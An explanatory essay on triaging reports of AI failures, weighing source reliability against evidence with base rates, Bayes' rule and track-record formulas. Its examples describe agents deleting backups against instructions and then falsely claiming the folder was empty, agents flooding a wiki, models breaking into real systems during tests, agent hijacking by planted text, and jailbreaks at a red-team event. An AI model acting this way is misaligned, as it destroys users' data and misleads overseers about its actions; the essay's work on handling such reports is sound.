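# Weighing source credibility against evidence when triaging reports of AI failures

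## How reports of AI failures arrive and what triage decides

Triage is the first sorting of incoming reports. Reports of AI failures describe misbehaviour, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice or an agent (a model that acts through software tools on a user's behalf) sending data where it shouldn't. They come from users, security researchers, paid bug hunters, volunteers at testing events, a developer's own staff and automated tools. Developers and regulators receive more reports than they can investigate, so someone has to decide which to look into, in what order, and which to close. That person can judge a report by who sent it and what it contains.

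Suppose two reports arrive on the same morning. One is an email from a researcher whose earlier findings made the news. The researcher writes that the company's coding agent has hidden failed tests from users many times and that someone should look at it urgently, but includes no transcript, date or model version. The other report comes through a web form, from an account created an hour earlier. It includes the model version, the settings, the time and a complete transcript in which the agent deletes a folder of backups against instructions, then tells the user that the folder had always been empty.

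The email gives the triager nothing to test yet. The triager must decide whether the sender's name alone justifies having an engineer spend an afternoon in the logs, replying to ask for one example, or neither. With the transcript, the triager can try a replay, running the same input again on the same model version and settings to see whether the failure recurs. But the sender may have edited or invented the transcript, and the account has no history that would make this less likely. For both reports, the triager also has to decide whether the behaviour breaks any policy, whether somebody has already reported it, which team owns it and how long it can wait.

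Source reliability is how often a reporter's claims have been, or can be expected to be, correct. Information credibility is how well the evidence supports one particular claim, whoever makes it. The email comes from a reliable source, but its claim is poorly supported. The transcript supports its claim well, but there is no data on the reliability of its source.

### Where reports come from

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. It lists the ways a possible incident can come to light, including automated monitoring, escalation by employees, support tickets, reporting forms, and notice from regulators or the press. Whatever the route, OpenAI's procedure then calls for deciding whether the event is an AI safety incident, how severe it is, and which internal teams need to know.

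The information a triager receives depends on the channel. In-product feedback and content-report forms serve ordinary users, who may not know which model version they were using. Many companies offer outside researchers only an email address. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel object that email doesn't let researchers stay anonymous while helping to reproduce and fix the flaw, and doesn't help the company sort the reports it receives.

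Bug bounties, which pay for valid reports, are the most structured of the common channels. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, reviewed the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. They found that 40% ran a bounty, about 16% ran a program that accepted reports without paying, and 36% had no public channel. Only 18% mentioned AI-specific problems in their policies.

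Red-team events gather volunteers to attack a system under agreed rules. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes one at the DEF CON 32 hacking conference, where participants received documents stating what the model was for, submitted statistical evidence through a dedicated platform, and could take disputes to an independent panel. Reports also come from staff. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) says that any OpenAI employee may flag suspected misbehaviour for review by the safety and alignment teams. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* provides an anonymous line for wider concerns.

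Other routes bypass the developer. The AI Incident Database collects cases that have appeared in the news. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University handles security flaws that affect several companies, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA takes incident reports from organisations. Newer AI laws also create reporting channels.

### Flaw, hazard, vulnerability, incident

A triager who files a report under the wrong term may send it to a team that has no use for it. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues define *flaw* most broadly, as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone or something to violate an explicit or implicit policy about the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. An *incident* is a real-world event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. A *hazard* or *vulnerability* is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident.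 Safety engineers use *hazard*, and security professionals use *vulnerability* for threats to software.

If the deleted backups were a customer's real files, the deletion is an incident, and the agent's tendency to ignore the instruction is the flaw behind it. If a tester had found the same behaviour on dummy files, a safety engineer would call it a hazard. If a stranger could trigger it by planting text in a web page that the agent reads, a security team would call it a vulnerability. A flaw report is a submitted claim that an AI system broke a stated or implied policy, whether or not harm followed.

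Some AI failures fit the definition of a flaw but fall outside narrower reporting categories. In September 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective had found roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The EU code of practice that OpenAI had signed sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and for serious harm. A wiki full of agents' posts easily fits the definition of a flaw, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* pointed out that it is not clearly a security breach or serious harm.

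### What reporting forms collect

Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argued in *Position* that AI lags far behind software security in handling outside reports. They proposed standard report forms with rules of engagement for researchers, broad disclosure programs with legal protection for good-faith testing, and shared infrastructure to pass reports on to everyone affected. In their summary of the proposal, Longpre and Appel say a report should include the system, timestamps, a description of the flaw, how to reproduce it, the policy it violates, and tags that help set priorities. For bad outputs, they also want the report to state how often the output appears in response to relevant prompts. This frequency matters because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a single screenshot can't show whether the failure occurs in one run out of two or one out of ten thousand.

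The FLARE-AI project, published in June 2026, put the existing forms side by side. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, among them AI developers, incident databases, bounty platforms and security coordinators. The forms have little in common, as half of them are enough to show:

| Form | Accepts | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
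|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security bounty on Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | 4 | 7 | No |
| OpenAI, content report | Safety incidents | 6–9 | 12–15 | No |
| Anthropic, on HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| CERT Coordination Center | Vulnerabilities | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | All types | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | Incidents | 15 | 53 | No |

Only three of the 12 forms, those marked "Yes", allow anonymity. Anonymity protects people who fear retaliation, but it makes follow-up questions and verification harder. It also hides the reporter's track record, so the triager has to judge the report on its contents.

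A long report can still lack the details needed to fix a problem. Developers told the FLARE-AI team that they need to know the model, its version, the access route and the user's location. Anthropic's Claude, for instance, comes in several families, versions and modes, and people reach it through a website, a programming interface or someone else's product. Most of the 12 reporting systems collect only the model's name, or leave the rest to a free-text box. Without the version and route, a triager may test the prompt on the wrong system, fail to reproduce the problem, and close an accurate report. Recipients also said it was critical to know whether the reporter has gone public or is about to, but only the CERT and Google forms collect this information.

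Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system, to deal with these gaps. The form starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether harm has already occurred, whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw, and whether child sexual abuse material is involved. The first two answers determine which later questions appear. If the third answer is yes, the form blocks the submission and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, since even possessing the evidence can be a crime. The form has up to 30 fields, of which six are compulsory, and contact details are optional. It produces a machine-readable file that the reporter can keep or send to several developers, databases and coordinators at once.

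Security researchers tested early versions of FLARE-AI by filing flaws they had already found, and their complaints led to changes such as an "unknown" option for the model. Nobody has yet measured FLARE-AI's effect on triage, and Longpre and colleagues leave its effect on reporting rates and efficiency to future work. It could plausibly reduce the triage workload or add to it, because fuller reports take less time each but easier filing should bring more of them. Some of the researchers consulted were already worried about large numbers of near-duplicate reports whose prompts differ by only a few words.

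### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

In March 2026 OpenAI opened a public bounty for AI abuse and safety risks that do not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). It covers agents that take harmful actions, including when an attacker's text hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak data. It also covers exposure of OpenAI's proprietary information and evasion of account controls such as bans. OpenAI's Safety and Security Bug Bounty teams triage the submissions and may move them between the safety program and the older security program. The platform company Bugcrowd hosts the safety program, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*.

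To meet the evidence requirements, a hijacking must work at least 50% of the time, and a report of some other harmful action by an agent must indicate "plausible and material harm". The backup-deleting transcript would have a fair chance under the second rule, whoever sent it, while the famous researcher's email would need much more evidence. The 50% rule keeps triagers from spending time on flukes, but it is a high bar for a product with many users, because an attack that works one time in twenty still succeeds about 500 times when tried on 10,000 people.

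OpenAI treats jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's restrictions, as out of scope. Its examples include getting a model to use rude language or return information anyone could find with a search engine. It handles some dangerous jailbreaks separately through the *Bio Bug Bounty*, a private program that now pays $50,000 for a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's biological safeguards. SecurityWeek reported that Google's AI bounty also excludes jailbreaks and alignment issues, although Google still encourages people to report them.

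These exclusions are typical. Piao and colleagues found 11 mentions of jailbreaking in vendors' policies, three of which accepted it as in scope, and seven mentions of hallucination (confident false output), one of which did. Vendors usually said that the behaviour was expected of a language model or had no demonstrable security impact, and five cited poor reproducibility. Yet most of the public incidents in the study concerned content safety. The best-organised channels are therefore a poor fit for many public failures, and a triager who closes such a report as out of scope without forwarding it has not shown that it was wrong.

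### The two errors and what they cost

A false positive is a report that triage accepts for investigation but that turns out to describe no real problem. Investigating it takes staff time and delays work on any real problem waiting in the queue. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that Google stopped taking product vulnerability reports through its bounty for open-source software in October 2026, after invalid AI-generated submissions overwhelmed its reviewers. Keverenge (2026) notes in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* that Google had warned in March about a surge in reports that included hallucinated bugs.

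A false negative is a real failure that triage closes or never reads. It mostly harms other people: users who keep encountering the failure and, because similar systems often share flaws, other developers' customers. Piao and colleagues describe a team that told the makers of several commercial language systems about an attack using invisible characters. The team got little response, and most of the makers did not fix the problem at the time.

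Reducing one of these two errors can increase the other. Google's pause spared its reviewers bad reports but also shut out good ones that would have come the same way. False positives are also easier to notice, because the investigation ends with nothing, whereas a wrongly closed report looks just like a rightly closed one until the failure surfaces somewhere else. A team that learns only from its own records will therefore see the hours it wasted but not most of the reports it wrongly closed, and will tend to become too strict.

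### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule, from probability theory, gives a way to combine what the triager believed beforehand with what the report adds. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before looking at the evidence. A natural starting point for estimating them is the base rate, the share of similar reports that turn out to be valid. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds, which are the odds that the claim is true given the evidence.

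Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in ten reports from new accounts is valid, so the prior odds for the new account's report are 1 to 9. Suppose also that 60% of valid reports include a complete transcript and settings, compared with 10% of invalid ones. The likelihood ratio for a report that includes them is 60/10, or 6, so the posterior odds are 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. If a replay then reproduces the deletion, and that result is 40 times as probable for a valid report as for an invalid one with an equally good transcript, the odds rise to 240 to 9, a probability of about 96%.

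The researcher's email starts with a higher prior probability, perhaps 50% if half of that person's earlier reports held up. But a vague accusation is nearly as easy to write when it is false as when it is true, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the probability stays near 50%. Asking the researcher for a single transcript would do more to change that probability than thinking further about who sent the email.

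## How often reports turn out to be valid

The calculations above used invented base rates of one in ten for new accounts and one in two for the well-known researcher. A working triager needs a source for such numbers. Many people skip this step and judge a claim only by the evidence for it, ignoring how often claims of that kind are true. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect.

### The taxi-cab problem

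The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky demonstrated base-rate neglect with a story about a taxi's hit-and-run accident at night. In the city, 85% of the taxis are green and 15% are blue. A witness says the taxi was blue. When the court tests the witness under similar conditions, the witness identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. How likely is it that the taxi was blue?

The most common answer was 80%, which is too high. If the witness watched 100 taxis in the city's proportions, 15 would be blue and 85 green. The witness would correctly call 12 of the blue taxis blue and mistakenly call 17 of the green ones blue, so only 12 of the 29 taxis called blue, or 41%, would be blue. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, prior odds of 15 to 85 and a likelihood ratio of 4 (80/20) give posterior odds of 60 to 85. The testimony nearly triples the probability that the taxi is blue, but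 it is still more likely to be green.

A triager who thinks a report looks real is in the same position as the witness. Suppose that first impression is right 80% of the time, for valid and invalid reports alike. If 15% of incoming reports are valid, a report that looks real has a 41% chance of being valid. If only 5% are valid, the chance is 17%.

Kahneman and Tversky also tried a version in which the two companies were the same size but green taxis caused 85% of the accidents. The arithmetic is the same, but the typical answer fell to about 60%. People paid more attention to the base rate when it suggested a cause, presumably careless drivers at the green company. Triagers may likewise give less weight to a validity rate shown alone on a dashboard than to the same rate with a reason for it.

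### Which reports count as similar

Critics, including the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, replied that people who answer 80% may not be making a mistake, because the city-wide share of blue taxis isn't obviously the right starting point. If the blue company does most of the night work, the chance that a taxi on that street at that hour was blue is higher than 15%. This is the reference-class problem, which arises because any single case belongs to many classes that can have different rates.

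The backup-deletion transcript could be grouped with all reports the company received this year, with those from new accounts, with those that include a full transcript, or with those of agents destroying files. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist, but the narrower the class, the fewer reports it contains. If only three earlier reports match on every point, and two were valid, the observed rate is 67%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 99%.

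One way around this is to start with a broad class that has plenty of cases and treat the narrower details as evidence. In the earlier example, this method gave 40% for a new-account report with a complete transcript. A triager who looked up the rate for such reports directly would also find 40%, since both figures come from the same records. Doing both is a mistake because it counts the transcript twice. Starting from 40% and multiplying the odds by the transcript's likelihood ratio of 6 would give 80%.

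The triager still has to decide how far back the records should go. This choice has recently made a large difference in software security, where the best figures come from.

### What bug bounties have measured

Bounty programs produce most of the published rates, because they have to decide whether to pay for each report. Facebook received 14,763 submissions in 2013, of which 687 (4.65%) were valid and eligible for a reward, according to The Next Web's *Facebook paid 330 security researchers $1.5M in 2013* (2014). In the mid-2010s, HackerOne's *Introducing Reputation* gave an average rate of 19% for programs on the company's bounty platform, with some as low as 6%.

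Facebook's rate has changed since those figures. In 2021 its parent company received around 25,000 reports and paid bounties on just over 800, about 3% (Meta, 2021). Four years later it received around 13,000 and counted almost 800 as valid, about 6% (Meta, 2025). The rate roughly doubled because the number of bad reports fell, while the number of good ones hardly changed. A triager who saw only the percentages could easily have concluded that researchers were finding more bugs.

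A bounty program's published rate can also be somewhat lower than the share of reports whose central claim is true. An accurate report may earn nothing because someone else sent it first or the product is out of scope. Reports that triagers wrongly close also count as invalid.

### curl, from one in six to one in twenty and back

The best-documented case is curl, an open-source data transfer tool that runs on perhaps 30 billion devices and services. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, regularly publishes the project's figures. The project opened a bounty in 2019, and Stenberg estimated in a conference talk that for years about one report in six described a real security flaw (summarised in Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*).

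The rate fell sharply in 2025. Stenberg wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (July 2025) that only about 5% of that year's submissions had been genuine vulnerabilities. About 20% were "AI slop", plausible text from a language model with no real flaw behind it. Three or four members of the security team spent between half an hour and three hours each on every report. With one genuine report in twenty, the team spent at least 30 hours per real vulnerability, even if only three people spent half an hour each on every report.

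Stenberg had already tried to stop bad reports in May 2025, when he announced that every reporter would have to declare any use of AI and that the project would instantly ban anyone who sent slop. He said the project had not yet seen one valid report made with AI's help. Neither measure worked for long. Brockmeier writes that reporters admitted to using AI in the first three or four reports and then stopped admitting it, and that banned users could open a new account the next day. By early 2026 Stenberg estimated that one report in 20 or 30 described a real flaw, and at the end of January curl shut the bounty down.

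The confirmed rate recovered within three months. The project returned to HackerOne in March, without offering rewards, and in April Stenberg reported in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that the rate was back at 15–16%. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 pace, and almost all of them showed signs of AI use. By November curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, as many as its bounty had produced between 2019 and July 2025.

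Ending the bounty may have driven away some people who wanted quick money, but it probably doesn't explain the whole recovery. Just after the closure, Stenberg's early data suggested that the change might make little difference. In a poll he called unscientific, developers of Firefox, Python, the Linux kernel and many other projects told him they had seen the same improvement. HackerOne's head of operations also noted a change across the industry. *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026) dates the surge in reports to the release of more advanced AI tools in February and says that the ratio of good reports to bad has since improved, but gives no percentage.

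Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Copilot or Culprit?*, found a similar pattern in a broader set of 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects, filed between January 2024 and September 2026. Among reports that involved AI and had received a verdict, the valid share rose by 4.89 percentage points per quarter. Reports in which AI had helped to reproduce the bug had 2.25 times the odds of being valid, while AI help with writing the report was not associated with validity. The researchers could recognise AI use only when the discussion revealed or suggested it, so their comparison group probably includes many reports whose senders used AI without saying so.

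A rule to close every AI-written report would have seemed justified in May 2025. By August, it would have wrongly closed a valid report to curl from a Google team that uses an AI agent to find flaws. By the following spring, it would have closed nearly all reports, including most of those describing real vulnerabilities. The base rate of valid reports had recovered by then, and the likelihood ratio of AI authorship had also changed. At first, signs of AI were strong evidence against a report because no valid report had shown them. Once nearly all reports showed them, valid or not, the ratio was close to 1, and the signs were almost useless for triage.

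A rule based on past averages would have failed in a less noticeable way. In April 2026, a twelve-month average for curl would have come mostly from months in which about one report in twenty was valid, so a triager using it would have started with an estimate about a third of the actual rate.

### Better reports, more work

A rising validity rate doesn't necessarily make triage easier. In *Needle problem?*, Casey Ellis (2026), who helped build the bounty platform Bugcrowd, relays figures from a conference talk about Microsoft's queue. Submissions had grown tenfold to around 10,000 a month. The share with "nothing to fix" had peaked at 42% and since fallen to 24%, but an engineer needed at least an hour to establish that a reported problem didn't exist.

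At one hour each, the empty 24% of 10,000 reports take 2,400 hours a month, roughly the full working time of 15 engineers. Ellis doesn't say how many reports were arriving when the share peaked at 42%. If it was still the old volume of 1,000 a month, the empty reports took only 420 hours. The wasted hours have fallen since that peak only if Microsoft was already receiving more than about 5,700 reports a month.

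The other 76% were not necessarily valid by bounty programs' standards. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* (2026) counts 2,531 reports eligible for payment in the year to June 2026, or about 210 a month. Dividing that by 10,000 would give a misleading rate because the periods don't match, but eligibility for a reward is clearly a much narrower test than having something to fix.

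### One filter at two base rates

Because so many reports need an hour of skilled work, teams put a cheaper check in front of the engineers. Consider a filter that passes 90% of valid reports and 10% of invalid ones, a likelihood ratio of 9. These are its results on 1,000 reports at curl's normal rate and at its 2025 rate:

| | 15% valid | 5% valid |
|---|---|---|
| Valid reports received | 150 | 50 |
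| Valid reports passed | 135 | 45 |
| Invalid reports passed | 85 | 95 |
| Share of passed reports that are valid | 61% | 32% |
| Valid reports closed by mistake | 15 | 5 |

The filter is equally accurate in both columns. But an engineer who works only on the reports it passes would find most of them valid one year and most invalid the next, and might reasonably conclude that the filter had broken. For 61% of passed reports to be valid at the lower base rate, the filter would have to pass only about 3% of invalid reports while still passing 90% of valid ones.

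The last row shows the opposite case, in which incoming reports improve and the same filter closes more real problems. It closes 15 per 1,000 reports instead of 5, and 30 if the volume also doubles. A team that tightened its filter during a bad year therefore has a reason to loosen it when quality recovers, but it won't see that reason in the reports that pass, because they will look better than ever.

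### Why the rate for AI misbehaviour is harder to set

No AI developer appears to publish the share of its safety reports that turn out to be valid. OpenAI, for example, has announced what its safety bounty covers but not how many submissions are valid. Outsiders can't easily calculate the share themselves, because recipients of AI flaw reports don't share them with other groups by default, as Longpre and colleagues note. A developer can calculate a rate from its own reports, but it has little to compare it with.

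The closest public evidence comes from the DEF CON 32 red-team event of August 2024, which targeted OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), 495 people produced 200 flaw reports, and reviewers sent most of them back at the first stage because the flaw was insignificant. The share sent back doesn't measure how many reports were invalid, because participants could revise and resubmit, and many of the returned reports showed something that had really happened. For example, a report might show one prompt that got a harmful answer, but the reviewers wanted evidence of a systematic failure.

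The standard also changed during the event. At the start, a single successful prompt earned nothing. Later on the first day, the reviewers introduced a $50 award for interesting single prompts, alongside $500 for systematic failures. Participants then submitted so many single-prompt jailbreaks that the reviewers stopped paying for them at the end of the day. The same jailbreak could therefore have earned nothing in the morning, $50 in the afternoon and nothing again the next day, although the model's behaviour hadn't changed.

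In November 2026, Anthropic's scanning service sent the curl project 45 suspected vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*. The maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, decided that three were not bugs and found one completely wrong. That means 11% of the reports were valid if only vulnerabilities count, and 91% if any real defect does. Curl had recently raised its bar for the lowest severity level, so some of the ordinary bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier.

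People can usually agree whether a software defect exists and argue only about how serious it is, but with AI behaviour they may also disagree about whether there is a defect at all. McGregor and colleagues found that whether an answer was harmful could depend on why the user wanted it, or on the laws and customs of the user's country. Whether a report counts as valid can also depend on a company's frequency threshold. Under its 50% rule, OpenAI could record a hijacking that succeeds 30% of the time as invalid when another company would record it as valid.

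Unresolved reports can also change the share that counts as valid. Liu and colleagues submitted 53 bug reports to test their advice on good reporting. Maintainers had accepted 37 and were still undecided on 14, so the acceptance rate was 70% of all the reports but 95% of those with a definite verdict. A queue of AI safety reports, with vaguer standards and slower investigations, could easily have a larger undecided share, and its base rate would then depend heavily on whether the total includes undecided reports.

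The share of reports that turn out to be valid can also change quickly because the systems themselves change. Most of the reports at the DEF CON event concerned content filtering, and while processing them the reviewers discovered that they had connected OLMo to its safety filter in a more permissive way than intended. When the filter detected a harmful request, it only prompted the model again with an added instruction to refuse, so the model could still answer. Changing that one setting would probably have changed how many jailbreak reports held up. Developers change such settings, and replace whole models, several times a year, so last year's rate for reports that "the model ignored its safety rules" may not apply to the current product.

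### When "that has never happened" stops being true

Some claims about AI are so unusual that there are no earlier reports to count. Suppose a company had told an AI developer in early 2026 that one of the developer's models had broken into the company's servers during a safety test. A triager would have had good reason to doubt the report, because developers run such tests in simulated environments and no similar case was publicly known.

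Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that a misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

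These disclosures should change how a triager reads the same letter. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the letter includes a server log 40 times as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false. With a prior of one in 1,000, the log raises the probability that the claim is true to only about 4%, and a busy triager might close the report. With a prior of one in 20, the same log raises that probability to about 68%.

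Even before the disclosures, the old prior was weaker than it looked, because a run of tests with no known incident doesn't show that the rate is zero. If 300 independent tests produce no incident, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, or ten incidents per thousand tests, at the usual 95% confidence level (a rule of thumb divides 3 by the number of tests). This calculation also assumes that somebody would have noticed any incident that occurred.

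It is much less clear how far the prior should rise. The disclosures establish that such incidents have happened at three developers, but they don't show how many outside companies have wrongly made the same accusation, and calculating a validity rate requires both numbers. Publicity could also lead to more mistaken claims, as administrators who find odd traffic in their logs start to suspect an AI model. A prior of one in 20 is no better supported than one in 100, but either would justify asking the company for the intrusion's time and source address and comparing them with the developer's own test logs.

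## Calculating how much a reporter's record should count

A base rate describes a whole class of reports. For someone who has reported before, the triager also has a track record, the list of that person's past submissions and how the company resolved each one. A simple formula combines the two:

probability that the next report is valid = (valid reports + k × base rate) / (all reports + k)

The constant k sets how many reports the base rate counts for. With k = 10, the triager adds ten imaginary reports to everyone's record and assumes they were valid at the base rate. If that rate is 10%, one of the ten was valid. A newcomer with no reports therefore gets 1/10, or 10%. A veteran with 40 valid reports out of 50 gets 41/60, or 68%, rather than the raw 80%.

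### Short records and the choice of k

Statisticians call this method beta-binomial updating. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) lists it among the standard ways to estimate a source's reliability from outcomes. Its main benefit in triage is to stop people from reading too much into a short record. Someone whose first two reports were valid has a raw rate of 100%, but the formula gives 25%. Three invalid reports lower a newcomer's estimate only from 10% to 8%, so a bad start doesn't exclude anyone.

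The choice of k makes a large difference, as these results for a 10% base rate show:

| Record | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reports | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0 valid out of 3 | 4% | 8% | 9% |
| 2 valid out of 2 | 55% | 25% | 13% |
| 40 valid out of 50 | 77% | 68% | 45% |

The right value of k depends on how much reporters differ in accuracy. If they were all equally accurate, differences between their records would be luck, and k should be very large. A small k suits a queue that mixes skilled professionals with people who paste in unchecked scanner output, because even a short record is then informative. In the probability model behind the formula, a 10% base rate and k = 10 imply that only about one reporter in 500 is right more than half the time. A program with a dozen good professionals among its few hundred reporters should therefore use a smaller k or give the professionals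 their own base rate. It can choose k by checking which value would have best predicted the accuracy of reporters' later reports from their earlier ones.

### Which past reports to count

The formula assumes that the next report will be like the previous ones. *From Unreliable Sources*, an essay on how intelligence services assess informants, argues that this is often untrue of human sources. Most have made too few claims on any one topic to give a meaningful rate, and their reliability can change with the topic and the circumstances. An adversary can also exploit the count by supplying many true but unimportant reports and then one damaging falsehood.

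Somebody who has correctly reported 60 broken links in a chatbot's help pages might then claim that the company's agent is leaking customer data. The triager would do better to treat this person as a newcomer and start from 10%, rather than the 61/70 (87%) that the formula gives, because none of the 60 reports involved an agent's behaviour.

Von Sydow and colleagues point out that the method assumes completely reliable final outcomes, but a closed ticket may only mean that nobody looked. Suppose a reporter has four valid reports, two that investigators found to be wrong, and four that triagers closed unread. Counting all ten gives a score of 25%, while counting only the six that somebody investigated gives 31%. The second score is usually better, because if unread reports count against the reporter, a low score leads triagers to skip more of their reports, which lowers the score further.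 The second score will be somewhat too high if triagers opened only this person's most promising reports.

### Adding a replay

A replay gives the triager evidence that doesn't depend on the reporter's word. Let it succeed for 90% of true claims and 2% of false ones. The likelihood ratio is then 45 for a success (90/2) and about 0.1 for a failure (10/98). Applying these to the newcomer's prior odds of 1 to 9 and the veteran's 41 to 19 gives:

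| Evidence | Newcomer | Veteran |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 10% | 68% |
| One replay succeeds | 83% | 99% |
| One replay fails | 1% | 18% |
| Two independent tests succeed | 99.6% | 99.98% |
| Two independent tests fail | 0.1% | 2% |
| One succeeds and one fails | 34% | 91% |

A newcomer's report that has passed a replay (83%) ranks above a veteran's untested report (68%). Sorting the queue by reputation alone would put them in the wrong order.

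The veteran's report starts out 58 percentage points more likely to be true than the newcomer's. The gap shrinks to 16 points after one successful replay of each report and to less than half a point after a second independent success. The ratio of their odds stays at about 19 to 1, but once both reports are more than 99% likely to be true, the difference no longer affects what anyone should do. A reporter's reputation matters most when a claim rests only on their word, and it matters less as people test the claim directly. If false claims could never pass the test, a single success would make the reporter's record irrelevant.

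The reporter's record can still help decide how much testing a report needs. To reach 95%, the newcomer's report needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 171, and the veteran's needs about 9. One successful replay is enough for the veteran's report but not for the newcomer's. The record also matters again when test results conflict. After one success and one failure, the gap between the two reports is back to 57 percentage points, which is a good reason to run another test.

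An inflated record can do harm even after a test. The person who reported 60 broken links would still be at 41% after a failed replay, compared with 1% for a newcomer. Enough independent evidence corrects such mistakes. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, identify conditions under which people who misjudge the quality of their evidence still reach accurate beliefs.

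The second test must be able to catch errors that the first one missed. If the reporter's prompt contains a line telling the agent to pretend it deleted the files, running the prompt again will reproduce the pretence. Suppose half of the false claims that pass the first test would also pass the second, while true claims still pass 90% of the time. The second success then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.8, and the probability that the newcomer's report is true rises from 83% to 90% instead of 99.6%. Looking up the original session in the company's own logs would be a more independent check.

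### When the reporter's record still matters

The replay figures assume that the company runs the test itself. If it has to rely on a log or recording from the reporter, the reporter could fabricate it. Suppose that 90% of true claims and 2% of honest mistakes come with a convincing log, but that one false claim in five comes from someone willing to forge a log. The likelihood ratio falls from 45 to about 4, and the probability that the newcomer's report is true reaches only 32%. A history of genuine logs is useful here because the evidence depends on the reporter's honesty.

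Selective reporting is harder to detect because everything in the report may be true. If an agent misbehaves in 1% of sessions, someone who runs 200 sessions has an 87% chance of seeing it at least once and can send only the session that went wrong. A replay may confirm that the behaviour is possible, but the triager also needs to know how many other sessions the reporter ran and left out. A reporter who has given accurate counts in the past deserves more trust on this point than one who has only ever sent sessions that went wrong.

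Sometimes nobody else can test a claim, for example because the developer has withdrawn the model, the logs are gone, or the failure depended on a web page that no longer exists. The reporter's record may then be most of the evidence available, although it is only evidence about how such reports usually turn out.

### Bovens and Hartmann's model

The track-record formula gives the veteran 68% whether the veteran reports that an agent ignored an instruction or that it secretly copied itself to another company's servers. A triager should be slower to believe the second claim. The philosophers Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, offer a model that includes how likely the claim was before the report. They developed it for scientific instruments, but it applies equally to people.

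In the model, a source is reliable with probability r. A reliable source asserts the claim if it is true and never asserts it if it is false. An unreliable source asserts it with probability a, regardless of the truth. For a yes-or-no question, a = 0.5 means that an unreliable source is equally likely to answer yes or no.

If the claim is true, the triager can receive the report in two ways: from a reliable source, with probability r, or from an unreliable source that happens to make the claim, with probability (1−r)a. If the claim is false, only an unreliable source can have made it. Dividing the total probability in the true case by the probability in the false case gives the report's likelihood ratio:

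likelihood ratio = [r + (1−r)a] / [(1−r)a]

With r = 0.7 and a = 0.5, the ratio is 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, which raises a claim with a prior probability of 1% to about 5%. If unreliable sources would make the claim only 1% of the time, the ratio is 234 and the probability rises to 70%. The triager trusts the reporter equally in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how often an unreliable source would make the claim.

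The report also changes how far the triager should trust its source. Write h for the claim's prior probability. A reliable source makes the claim only when it is true, so with probability h, while an unreliable source makes it with probability a. Bayes' rule then gives:

trust after the report = rh / [rh + (1−r)a]

The updated trust in the reporter is higher than r only if h is greater than a. With h = 0.01, a = 0.5 and r = 0.7, trust falls from 70% to 0.007/0.157, or about 4%, while confidence in the claim rises from 1% to about 5%. Both changes can happen together because an unreliable source is by far the most likely explanation for the report, but a reliable one is still possible.

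People seem to reason roughly like this. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) asked participants about claims such as a nurse's advice to treat a severe cough by drinking plenty of fluids or, in another version, by taking Valium. Participants gave claims more weight when the source seemed reliable, and they trusted a source less after an unexpected claim. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch also found experimental support for Bovens and Hartmann's account of how trust changes.

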